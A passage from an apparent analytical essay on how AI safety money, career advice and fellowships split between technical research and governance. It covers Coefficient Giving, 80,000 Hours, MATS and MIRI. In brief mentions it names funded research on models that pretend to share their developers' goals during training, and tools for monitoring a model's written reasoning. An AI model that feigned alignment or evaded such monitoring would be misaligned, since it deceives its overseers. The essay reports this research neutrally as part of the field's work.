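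Favaloro was setting up a new technical team at the time, and it soon had a large budget. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, and more if enough good proposals came in. That was almost four times what the 2024 analysis had projected for all technical work other than evaluations in all of 2024. Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding.

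This fits Favaloro's account quite well, because technical spending plans rose sharply once he had hired people to assess proposals. A shortage of staff is a simpler explanation than a deliberate turn away from technical research in 2023 and 2024, which Open Philanthropy would have had to reverse very quickly. It could have done so, since AI models had improved and Open Philanthropy stressed in the call how soon human-level AI might arrive. The call doesn't show that technical research had priority over governance for new money, because Open Philanthropy was running a separate call for governance proposals at the same time.

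The call also shows how staff can influence which projects exist. It listed 21 research areas and marked some as favourites, including tests of whether a model would pretend to share its developers' goals during training. It warned that others, including new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, would face a high bar. Open Philanthropy admitted that the list favoured subjects its evaluators already knew, and did not claim they were objectively the most important. A team with different expertise would probably have produced a different list and attracted different proposals.

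The call invited applications from both experts and people who had barely thought about these subjects. One participant in a LessWrong discussion said that much of Open Philanthropy's funding for technical work went to people outside the main community concerned with existential risk. If so, its grants are better evidence of what Open Philanthropy wants done than of what members of the community want to do.

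The shortage of grantmakers continued after the organisation became Coefficient Giving. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world did the job. In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. When the organisation hired one person fewer, he said, that money usually sat in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving had closed one of its calls for proposals so that staff could spend more time looking for people to start new organisations.

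The blogger Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS. He had sometimes helped to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which takes on people for a month or two and gives away millions on their advice. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do this well if SFF could.

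Muehlhauser would not comment on particular groups, but he gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. It might want other donors so that it didn't depend too heavily on Coefficient Giving. It might have found a use for more money too soon after its last grant, or be waiting for a busy grantmaker to look at its application. Or it might do some good with the money, but less than Coefficient Giving expected from other grants. An outsider would see the same funding gap in each case, but the funder has ranked the organisation below its alternatives only in the last one.

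Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, questioned whether grantmakers were scarce. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety, or 28 for each of some 50 full-time grantmakers, and many of those 1,400 worked for companies or governments and needed no grants. A Coefficient Giving employee answered that the better comparison was with people who could work in the field if funded, and that finding them took much longer than renewing a grant. Both could be right, because there may be enough grantmakers to support the current field but too few to expand it quickly.

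### How funders judge governance proposals

Open Philanthropy gave an early reason for caution in its post on governance grants. It was often unsure whether achieving a policy goal would make a catastrophe more or less likely. For example, stricter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

The post compared two hypothetical grants of $1 million. The first has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise achieves nothing, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. The second has the same chance of success but also a 20 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. Open Philanthropy said it had met this risk of harm more often in governance than in technical alignment. A funder could therefore consider good laws as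 important as good research and still reject more policy proposals, because it expected more of them to backfire.

The head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, thought the problem was how funders judged proposals. His seven-part series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, appeared in 2025, after several major AI safety funders had turned CAIP down and it had run out of money. He had an obvious stake in the argument, but he published some of the rejection emails in full, which outsiders seldom see.

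His main complaint was that American AI governance had too few advocates relative to researchers. He estimated that there were three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had turned into detailed legislation or promoted to decision-makers. He argued that more research would do little good unless somebody campaigned for the existing ideas.

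He blamed the backgrounds of the people who chose the grants. Using LinkedIn and official biographies, he looked for political experience among the AI safety staff of five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. He found one clear political expert, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each person in the last group as 15 per cent of one, which gave the equivalent of five political experts and 19 researchers.

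The ratio of researchers to political experts depends on the weights given to the five borderline cases, some of which were jobs that Longview had yet to fill. It would be about two to one if all five counted only as political experts, and almost nine to one if they counted only as researchers. Researchers outnumber political experts either way, but that doesn't show that their backgrounds cause them to favour research, since funders that had already decided to support research would probably hire researchers to assess it.

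He also wanted funders to write down their criteria and give each proposal a score, which they could overrule if they explained why. He had spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness funding. In these, a programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and the organisers ranked the applications by score and published the results. AI safety funders told him much less. Open Philanthropy published criteria such as track record and cost-effectiveness, but said it assessed proposals "holistically" and gave CAIP no scores.

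Several grantmakers defended less formal methods. One feared that a target such as the number of meetings with congressional staff would encourage groups to arrange pointless meetings. The CAIP head replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund used formal criteria, though the series gives several examples of foundations that do. Another manager there once suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of catastrophe. He later decided that accurate estimates were so hard to make that funders mostly had to rely on judgement.

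The Long-Term Future Fund's managers do rate each proposal numerically, from −5 to +5, and at the time of the series a proposal needed an average of at least 2.9 to be funded. The fund had also published examples of grants it might make with budgets of different sizes, and most of those grants would have supported research in some way. If a manager already prefers research, a single overall rating can't correct for that preference.

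The emails offer less support for his claim that funders chose research over advocacy. Open Philanthropy told CAIP that it had an especially high bar for lobbying groups organised under section 501(c)(4), because "heightened sensitivities and less favorable tax treatment make donor dollars scarce". It also doubted CAIP's political skills. Several advocacy organisations were now doing great work, it said, but there were too few donors to fund them all. Longview similarly told CAIP that its donors could not fund all the promising opportunities in AI policy. CAIP may have lost the money to other policy groups rather than to researchers.

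Like the advocates, Apart Research, a research organisation, complained about vague feedback. It said it had been unlucky with the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews and had missed the chance to respond to the funder's doubts. Informal methods may disadvantage the groups that grantmakers know least about, but technical groups had trouble with them too. Not everyone wanted more rigour, however, and one reader in the discussion of Muehlhauser's post asked whether Coefficient Giving could solve its staff shortage by investigating grants less thoroughly. Hazell thought the field was already doing so.

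The CAIP head also claimed that Open Philanthropy was giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance. If he was right, governance was getting at least twice the roughly $50 million that Open Philanthropy reported for technical safety in 2024. He gave no breakdown, and the dataset records only $18.4 million for governance in 2023, so either spending rose very fast or the two figures cover different kinds of work. It is therefore unclear which area Open Philanthropy funded more by 2025.

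Funders made some changes in the direction he wanted. Open Philanthropy hired a politically experienced grantmaker in April 2025, Longview advertised for an AI policy specialist that June, and Coefficient Giving was recruiting for AI policy jobs in Washington in the summer of 2026.

### Donors, governments and companies in 2026

Coefficient Giving now spends far more than Open Philanthropy did when the LessWrong writer analysed its grants. A digest of funders on the Effective Altruism Forum counts 226 public AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million. Muehlhauser expected AI grants from Coefficient Giving's main donor, Good Ventures, to reach about $1 billion in 2026. The next table gives the digest's estimates for funders that have figures for both years.

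| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million |
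| BlueDot Impact | None | $4 million |

Many of these figures are rough guesses. The digest's 2026 figure for Longview, for instance, is double the increase shown on Longview's website during the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice because funders give to one another. Even so, Coefficient Giving accounts for about three-quarters of the 2025 total and just over half of the amount expected in 2026, so the field is becoming less dependent on one donor.

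None of these totals separates technical work from governance. Repeating the 2024 analysis has become harder without the central database it used, while the sums have grown. Muehlhauser gave examples of projects that Coefficient Giving wanted somebody to start, including a scorecard for AI companies, tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning, technology for verifying agreements, and more independent auditors. Several of these are technical AI governance, so they would be as hard to classify as evaluations were in 2024.

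Jaan Tallinn, who finances SFF, wants speed limits and off-switches for AI and laws that make developers liable for harm, though he also supports research on safety specifications and hardware controls. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. All of its $250 million counts as AI safety funding if the field includes every harm from AI, but not if it includes only catastrophic ones.

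Government money adds to the difficulty, and the genealogy's compiler argues that it overtook philanthropy around 2023. The dataset lists about $339 million from governments, or 44 per cent of the value of all individual grants. The largest amounts are $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million for a programme at the British research agency ARIA, and $36.5 million for Canada's AI safety institute.

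But many of these sums are multi-year budgets, such as Canada's over five years and Australia's over four, that governments have announced but may not have spent yet. The dataset also has no overall figure for Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving after 2024. The $400 million in the digest for 2025 alone is more than all the government money in the dataset, so philanthropy was probably still ahead that year unless governments spent much more than the dataset shows.

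Governments put much of this money into institutes that test AI models. The dataset lists $96.7 million for evaluations, almost all from 2024 and 2025, and most of it went to institutes in Canada, Australia and the European Union. Only $1.5 million of the total came from Open Philanthropy, although the 2024 analysis found about $19 million in evaluation grants from that funder. Government money could therefore make the field look more technical or more concerned with governance, depending on how the grants are classified.

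Much of AI companies' safety spending doesn't appear in grant databases because it goes to their own staff and computers. If the 373 safety employees Glass.ai found at four companies cost an average of $500,000 each, a figure chosen only for illustration, their employers would spend about $187 million a year on them, before paying for computing power. That would be almost half of what Coefficient Giving gave to the whole field in 2025. Most of these employees probably do technical work, so including them would raise the technical share of total spending. But the companies also sell the models their safety staff work on, so some of this spending would make sense even if they weren't concerned about catastrophe.

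Companies make a few outside grants. The AI Safety Fund, run by the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), gave about $9.2 million for evaluations in two rounds in 2024 and 2025. Investors have put much more into safety businesses. The dataset includes $268.5 million for five start-ups, $50 million of it for Goodfire, which works on interpretability. It includes only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability. The compiler keeps investments separate from grants because investors expect a profit.

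Some company commitments have no stated dollar value. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power over four years to its new Superalignment team, which would work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024. The dataset records both events but leaves the promise out of its totals because OpenAI never said how much it was worth.

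## What do career advice and career moves show?

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of high-impact careers, and technical AI safety research dropped from first to second. Its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* gives nine reasons for the change, and fewer than half concern how important governance is. The new ranking is therefore a less direct statement of priorities than it might seem to people who use the list to find out where they could do the most good.

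| Reason for ranking governance first | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| It can reduce several dangers besides misaligned AI, such as catastrophic misuse and lasting totalitarianism | Importance |
| Strategic decisions about AI development may give people more time for technical safety work | Importance |
| Even after a technical breakthrough, companies will probably need rules to make them use it consistently | Importance |
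| Policy staff inside the main AI organisations can have a critical influence on the technology | Importance |
| Governance is a less developed field than technical research | Neglect |
| Industry is resisting policies that would reduce risk, so more people may need to argue for them | Neglect |
| The number of governance jobs is growing fast, and governments are readier to act | Available jobs |
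| Experts are increasingly excited about technical AI governance | Other people's opinions |
| Many technically skilled people are choosing governance because they expect to achieve more there | Other people's opinions |

Only the first four reasons are judgements of importance. They would still be true if thousands of people already worked in governance or if nobody was hiring, but 80,000 Hours might then have left governance in second place. The reasons about neglect and jobs could have moved governance up the list even if 80,000 Hours had thought the two fields equally important. The last two reasons are harder to classify, because the experts and career-changers may themselves have been thinking about neglect or jobs.

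80,000 Hours said in a later version of the list that it ranked careers roughly by expected impact, assuming that a person was equally suited to each. The ranking therefore showed where it thought one more person would do the most good, not which field it thought mattered more overall.

80,000 Hours added that technical research was still "extremely valuable" and would be the best option for many people. It also said that the two fields had a "blurry boundary" and that some work could fall under either. An engineer who followed the new advice and went into technical AI governance might build the same tests for dangerous capabilities as one who followed the old advice, so the swap in ranking changed less than it appears to.

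### The advice in 2025 and 2026

The next big change was about which problems to work on. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would put its new effort into helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. It thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030. It would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. Its old articles would stay online, and its job board would still list other jobs if they met a higher standard.

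One reader replied that 80,000 Hours was giving up a trusted source of advice on many causes, which newer groups couldn't easily replace, and should have started a separate organisation for AGI. A staff member answered that they might still launch another site, but that the main question was how to use their existing staff and website. Accepting this loss is strong evidence that 80,000 Hours put AI ahead of other causes. The decision is much weaker evidence about which kinds of AI work it prioritised. One reason for the decision, also given in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), was that people could still influence AGI before governments and others settled the laws and norms. That reason favours governance work, but technical research fitted the new strategy just as well.

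Governance was still first and technical research second in September 2025. By June 2026 80,000 Hours had dropped the ranking. 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* instead labels six paths a "key bottleneck":

- AI safety field-building
- grantmaking
- pandemic prevention and biosecurity
- US electoral politics
- scaling organisations
- technical governance.

Technical safety research doesn't have the label, but neither do AI policy research, congressional staffing or AI policy work in the US government. Most of the other paths are listed alphabetically, so their order isn't a ranking. The claim that 80,000 Hours ranks governance above technical research is therefore out of date. It now emphasises shortages, and the one kind of governance work it singles out is the kind that overlaps most with technical work.

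The new list has separate entries for AI safety advocacy and AI safety field-building. The September 2025 list had neither, though it included recruiting talented people to work on pressing problems in general. In a career review that 80,000 Hours' *Narrations* released as audio, Aaron Gertler describes field-building as an overlooked path that may have more impact than research or policy.

In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) says it focuses on dangers such as AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological threats that AI makes worse. It argues that the problem is tractable now because people are still forming the laws, norms and institutions around AI. It doesn't generally favor technical work over governance, or the reverse.

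Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, was more direct that month in an interview with Qureshi (2026). He said people easily got the idea that AI safety needed technical researchers and had little use for anyone else. He compared the coming changes to an Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and said a problem such as concentration of power needed many non-technical people. When 80,000 Hours asked organisations it considered impactful which staff they lacked, many mentioned operations, which includes management, accounting and hiring. Todd also described communications as a huge bottleneck and saw a great need for people in policy and government.

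He still thought that misalignment and loss of control were probably the most important and neglected risks, and that more technical researchers would be welcome. This is compatible with the shortages he described, which are about whom to hire next.

Byrnes guessed that 80,000 Hours steered people towards governance and outreach about as much as towards technical work. The labels on the organisation's website provide a rough check. In June 2026, the site had 93 items labelled "AI policy" and 79 labelled "AI safety technical research", a split of 54 to 46 per cent if no item has both labels. These totals include many years of articles and podcasts, some of which may have had almost no audience, but they broadly support Byrnes's guess about technical work and governance.

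### Where people went

Advice shows what an organisation recommends, but people may ignore it or fail to get the jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports that 91 surveyed organisations attributed about 181 new placements to the group's job board. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21 per cent of the top candidates. These numbers are substantial for a small field, but the placements include every kind of job on the board, so they can't show whether the 2024 ranking sent more people into governance.

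Conor Barnes, who manages the board, wrote that a call for more people doesn't always lead to more hiring. Applicants often had excellent credentials but lacked the particular skills or background knowledge a role required, and organisations that needed people could have too few managers to supervise them, he explained. A person who wanted to work in governance might then take a technical job, or leave the field, without having changed their mind.

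Training programmes have better records of where individuals went.

| Group | People counted | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact's 2022 alignment course | All 342 people admitted | Online profiles and a survey | 123 (36%) working roughly full-time on AI safety by 2024, up from 18 at the start |
| MATS, first four programmes | 72 alumni, a 46% response rate | Survey in 2024 | 78% doing alignment or control research, including 29% working independently |
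| Nine fellowships, including MATS | 647 current participants and alumni | LinkedIn profiles | About 80% in AI safety |

The first row is the most informative about the whole class, because the organisers looked up everybody they had admitted. More than half of the alumni didn't answer the MATS survey, and people who had left the field may have been less likely to respond. Of an estimated 157 alumni, 72 responded, and 56 of those said they were doing alignment or control research. The true share would be 36 per cent if none of the alumni who didn't respond were doing that research, and 90 per cent if all of them were. The real figure is probably well inside that range.

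The last row comes from *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, whose writer had no formal definition of AI safety work and admitted to "eyeballing it a bit". Several readers were surprised that the share was so high. The sample also includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, so it may miss some who moved to unrelated careers and didn't list it.

A newer survey about MATS, which 123 alumni chose to answer in 2025, doesn't help much because the employer figures in MATS's analysis contradict one another. For one cohort of 18 people, 94 per cent supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent at a leading AI company. Some people might count in both categories, but the summary gives a range of 50 to 80 per cent or more for AI safety organisations, which is below most of the figures in the analysis's table.

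None of these totals separates technical work from governance well enough to compare the two. The MATS alumni included people in both areas. One was working on AI policy in the US government, and another was considering governance because it seemed to lack people with technical knowledge. A third was about to join Anthropic's technical staff and hoped the research would inform company policies as well as later safety work.

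### Admission rules

BlueDot's course was for beginners. It admitted 342 of 450 applicants, or 76 per cent, and only 18 of them already worked on AI safety. Of the 105 people the course seems to have added to the field, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in it. The organisers believed that most of the other 20 would not have entered the field without the course. The course may therefore have changed the direction of about 6 per cent of its participants, though it probably helped many of the others find work sooner. Because it taught alignment, it would have attracted few people who wanted to draft legislation.

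MATS is much harder to get into. For its summer 2026 programme, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers, roughly 5 per cent. Applicants chose from five tracks: empirical research, policy and strategy, technical governance, theory, and computing infrastructure. Language models screened the applications and scored those that passed. MATS used this formula for the empirical track:

Total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

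Half of the technical execution score came from machine learning engineering, 30 per cent from software engineering and 20 per cent from mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they wanted to join, by 0.85 if it was from an adjacent area, and by 0.60 if it was from a distant one.

Suppose two people score 8 out of 10 on everything, but one has directly relevant experience and the other comes from a distant field. The first gets a total of 8. The second's research score falls to 4.8, for a total of 6.4. The rule favours people who were already close to alignment research, which is sensible if the aim is to find people who can start work quickly. But if most of them are still in the field two years later, the programme may have taught them a lot without changing their direction. One respondent to the 2024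 survey did say that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and was unsure whether the change was for the better.

The tracks also divide people before anybody scores them. If MATS offered more places in policy and strategy, more of its alumni would probably end up in policy, even if applicants' preferences stayed the same. MATS may also have a skewed view of what employers want, because its interviews with them about how to prepare candidates better included some policy and governance roles but concentrated on technical AI safety.

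### Are newcomers steered into research?

Todd's remarks resemble a common complaint that newcomers learn to see research as the only serious way to contribute. The fellowship data give this complaint some support. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes six of the nine fellowships as mainly research programmes, and these account for 530 of the 665 places, or about 80 per cent. (Places outnumber people because some people held more than one.) Only Talos and Tarbell, with 83 places between them, focus on getting people into jobs.

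But research includes governance research as well as technical research. GovAI, which has 118 places in the data, trains people to study governance. A community could train equal numbers of governance and technical researchers and still have too few lobbyists, press officers and accountants. The head of CAIP made roughly this complaint about governance, where he wanted more advocates and fewer researchers. The 80 per cent figure is better evidence for his view than for the claim that technical alignment comes first.

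The imbalance may also be reasonable, because a fellowship is a natural way to learn research from a mentor, whereas an accountant or a press officer can learn the job almost anywhere. Todd said that people from business and many other fields already had the operations skills that AI safety groups needed, and could often move into operations roles within a couple of months. If so, a count of fellows will understate how many non-researchers are joining.

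### Moves between fellowships and employers

Switching between kinds of work is usually better evidence of priorities than a first choice, but the fellowship data shows few switches. It lists the ten most common pairings of programmes, which account for 77 links. The most frequent pairings are within one kind of work: MATS has 13 links with SPAR, another technical programme, and GovAI has 13 with ERA, which the writer places on the governance side. Only ten of the 77 links clearly cross between technical work and governance, six between MATS and ERA and four between MATS and Talos. The list omits rarer pairings, and more of those may cross over.

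Most people seem to stay on the side where they started, perhaps because of their skills. Ten moves between sides are too few to show a trend in either direction.

The best-documented moves between employers were departures from OpenAI. By the summer of 2024 two waves of alignment researchers had left, according to Raemon's *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* (2024). Several in the second wave said publicly that they had lost confidence in the company, and the post links to statements by two who left, Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo. OpenAI had used exit agreements to stop departing employees from criticising it, so the first wave's silence is little evidence of what they thought of the company. Kokotajlo had to give up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth to remain free to speak, though he apparently got it back, according to a commenter in the 2025 discussion *80,000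 Hours is producing AI in Context*.

Few people would risk that much money without a strong reason. But the reason was distrust of a particular company, and a researcher can leave OpenAI and continue the same research elsewhere. Such a move is a shift from technical work to governance only if the work also changes, as it may have when Christiano joined the US government's AI safety institute.

### The dispute over jobs at AI companies

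Critics have accused 80,000 Hours of sending idealistic people to the companies they consider most dangerous. An early post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, objected that the job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under "AI Safety", that some of these jobs looked like lobbying or engineering support, and that applicants got no warning about the companies' conduct. Staff replied that they had linked these listings to an article about the risks, but had accidentally removed the links while making other changes. They restored the links and took down one of the disputed jobs.

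In a July 2024 post, Raemon went further, accusing OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless and asking 80,000 Hours to stop listing its jobs altogether. He accepted that some people might do good there, but only if they had strong principles, a clear plan and a good understanding of the company, which 80,000 Hours couldn't check through a public job board. He also thought, with less confidence, that it should remove Anthropic's jobs. Another commenter, who had been complaining to 80,000 Hours staff for over a year, noted that the board still had 33 of them.

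One defender argued that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better for safety-conscious people to have them. Raemon answered that the departures suggested such people couldn't change much from inside. Another participant asked who would benefit from the listings, since anyone qualified for a safety job at OpenAI would already know about it. Her opponent agreed that the listings probably had little value for qualified people but thought the listings also did little harm. He said he would change his mind if many of the board's users were newcomers who ignored warnings and took a listing as a recommendation.

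Barnes replied to Raemon that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. He said the board aimed to show people jobs where they could work on an important problem or gain experience to do so later. He too had lost confidence that OpenAI would put existential safety first, and the board now listed only OpenAI's information security and direct safety jobs. His team later revised the board's text about OpenAI, and several critics called the revision an improvement.

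80,000 Hours was also becoming more cautious in its written advice. In August 2024, Koehler (2024) announced a revised version of the organisation's article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), and said that events since the first version had made the organisation more concerned about jobs at these companies. The article's recommendation is "it's complicated". It argues that most of these jobs speed up the development of dangerous systems, but that some in safety research, governance and security may be among the best available anywhere.

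The article also rejects the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so a talented person who takes a harmful job will probably make the harm worse. So 80,000 Hours has to believe that the jobs it lists do good, and can't defend listing them just by saying that the companies will hire somebody.

The argument started again in 2025, when 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel about AI. An academic who followed the links from its first video found that three of the top five jobs on the organization's job board were at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He argued that company safety research had often helped to improve products, and that company governance staff had encouraged misplaced trust in self-regulation. He used himself as an example, saying he had come to trust OpenAI more after writing a report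 with its researchers. Unknown to them, its leaders were at that time preparing the contracts that would later silence critics.

He also claimed that the flow of people into companies had weakened academic work on safety and governance. In his account, idealistic researchers who might have accepted university salaries felt free to take company jobs, and funders lost interest in universities because the exciting work seemed to be elsewhere. This is plausible, and he had seen the field from the inside, but he gave no figures for the decline. Other causes, such as the companies' much larger computers, could have drawn people away even without the job board. He suggested putting the risky jobs in a separate category or asking people a few questions before showing them those jobs.

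Barnes replied that the board's policy was not to list jobs that advance the capabilities of leading companies' models, and he asked for examples of any it had listed by mistake. He said he would never list a job he considered harmful, even in the hope that a reader would do less damage in it than somebody else. Another commenter thought the board's slogan, "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems", would lead readers to expect every listed job to do good. Barnes's reply answers that objection only if his team judges the jobs correctly, and some critics thought that no safety job at these companies could qualify because aligning superintelligence was impossible.

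The available figures suggest that few trainees go on to improve AI capabilities. Only one of the 72 respondents to the 2024 MATS survey described their work that way, as did two more alumni who answered late. The fellowship analysis estimated that 4.5 per cent of the alumni, around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Neither figure covers people who found jobs through 80,000 Hours. The 4.5 per cent also excludes alumni who joined the safety teams, which matters to critics who think those teams also help companies compete.

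The dispute is mostly about which employers to trust. Company jobs include governance and security as well as alignment research, so sending people to companies would put technical work first only if most of them did technical work there and would otherwise have worked on governance elsewhere. The academic's account suggests that some people fit this description, but it doesn't show how many.

### One funder behind grants and advice

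The August 2024 update in which 80,000 Hours announced the new ranking also recommended an article by Open Philanthropy describing the kinds of people it wanted to see enter AI governance. A footnote to that recommendation disclosed that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Open Philanthropy's grants and 80,000 Hours' advice are therefore not independent signals of what the community thinks is important.

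Whether two signals are independent can make a large difference to how much they show. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the community does or doesn't put governance first, and that a pro-governance signal is twice as likely if the community does put it first. Two independent signals would raise the odds to four to one, or 80 per cent. If the second signal only repeats the first, the odds stay at two to one, or 67 per cent. Grants and advice from organisations with a shared funder fall somewhere between these cases.

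A funder can influence career advisers without pressuring them. It tends to support advisers whose judgement it already trusts, and its grants help determine which jobs they can recommend. In June 2026, a month after Muehlhauser's post about the shortage of grantmakers, 80,000 Hours was calling grantmaking a key bottleneck. The staff of both organisations may have noticed the shortage independently, but an outsider can't count their views as two independent findings.

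However, 80,000 Hours doesn't simply copy its funder. It put governance first in 2024, months before Open Philanthropy's large call for technical research. It also publishes its reasons, so readers can judge them without trusting either organisation.

Career moves aren't fully independent of the funders either, because donors pay for many of the training places and the jobs that follow. MATS paid participants $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023, and only 30 per cent of the alumni in its survey said they would have taken part unpaid. Most trainees can therefore choose only from the kinds of work that somebody is willing to fund. This doubt applies less to people who give up money to change jobs, as Kokotajlo did, but there are far fewer of them.

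## What does MIRI's move from research to policy and communications show?

MIRI spent much of its history researching how to align very capable AI, then gave up most of that research to campaign for a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced systems. Few AI safety organisations have changed course so sharply or explained the change at such length, so MIRI comes up often in arguments about the community's priorities.

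### How MIRI's work changed

According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins started MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky looked into how to make such an AI safe, he concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment.

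| Period | Main work |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI |
| About 2003 to 2006 | Alignment, which Yudkowsky then called "Friendly AI" |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities interested in existential risk and in reasoning well |
| 2013 to 2016 | Agent foundations, and helping the alignment field outside MIRI to get started |
| 2017 to 2020 | Alignment research with more engineering in it |
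| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for a better plan, with smaller research programmes |
| 2023 onwards | Policy and communications, including technical governance research |

MIRI had therefore done outreach before, but mostly to people who might do technical work themselves. After 2013 it presented itself as a research body. In *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, Nate Soares, then its executive director, described MIRI as a non-profit working on "technical obstacles" to beneficial smarter-than-human AI (Soares, 2015). The appeal raised $631,957 from 263 donors, MIRI's largest total until then.

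In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI began to cut back its alignment work around then. It spent the next two years looking for another plan, talking with other researchers and writing up why it thought the situation was so bad.

MIRI adopted the new plan in 2023. Malo Bourgon, who had run MIRI's daily operations for years, took over from Soares in June after a trial period. That October, MIRI announced that technical research was no longer its top priority. It published the full strategy in January 2024 and a separate communications strategy in May, so people who date the change to 2024 are going by when MIRI explained it.

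MIRI's description of itself changed later than its priorities did. On 29 November 2023, Bourgon (2023), in his *Written statement* to a US Senate forum on AI, told legislators that MIRI studied "the technical challenges" of making smarter-than-human AI safe. Anyone who relied on that sentence would have classified MIRI under technical research, which it had just made a lower priority.

### Why MIRI gave up on research

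MIRI's leaders thought smarter-than-human AI might be only years away. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. MIRI's leaders also thought the alignment field knew far too little to be ready in time, and that most of its work avoided the hardest parts of the problem. If both views are right, research can succeed only if somebody first stops the development of more capable AI. An international agreement to do that became MIRI's main policy objective. Communications would support it, since governments were unlikely to agree to such a drastic step unless officials and voters understood the danger.

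MIRI had been deeply pessimistic for some time without making a halt its main cause, because it had thought an enforceable agreement even less likely than a technical solution. Two things then changed its mind:

- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected, which made them think there was less time for research.
- The public and policymakers took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for a shutdown in *TIME*, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

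MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same explanation more briefly, saying that MIRI had less hope of solving alignment in time and relatively more hope of agreements between governments.

This could reverse a decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that MIRI had once given research a 5 per cent chance of preventing extinction and a halt a 1 per cent chance, then lowered the first to 1.5 per cent and raised the second to 2 per cent. An organisation that wanted only to prevent extinction would switch from research to policy, even though its best option now looked less promising than before. Neither change alone would have been enough. MIRI published no such figures, but it said that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to work and that every other plan it knew of seemed worse.

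After the move, MIRI still aimed to get humanity safely through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. It says it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, but it would like people to wait until they know how to do so safely.

Soares and Yudkowsky hold a more radical view than this argument requires. They think humans shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather find ways to make people smarter, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. Others at MIRI had more hope for current research, and the board gave Soares, Yudkowsky and Bourgon separate research budgets because the three disagreed about which directions were promising.

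MIRI also changed its mind about whether publicity did harm. Staff said in comments on the October 2023 announcement that many people at MIRI had worried for years that talking about very powerful AI would excite others and lead them to develop it faster, and had also expected outsiders to dismiss them. MIRI's earlier reluctance to address the public is therefore weak evidence that it thought public opinion didn't matter.

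### Money and staff

MIRI's spending changed much less than its work. The figures up to 2024 come from MIRI's end-of-2024 update, and the later ones come from its December 2025 appeal (MIRI, 2025).

| Year | Spending |
|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million (projected in December) |
| 2026 | About $8 million (median projection), possibly more than $10 million |

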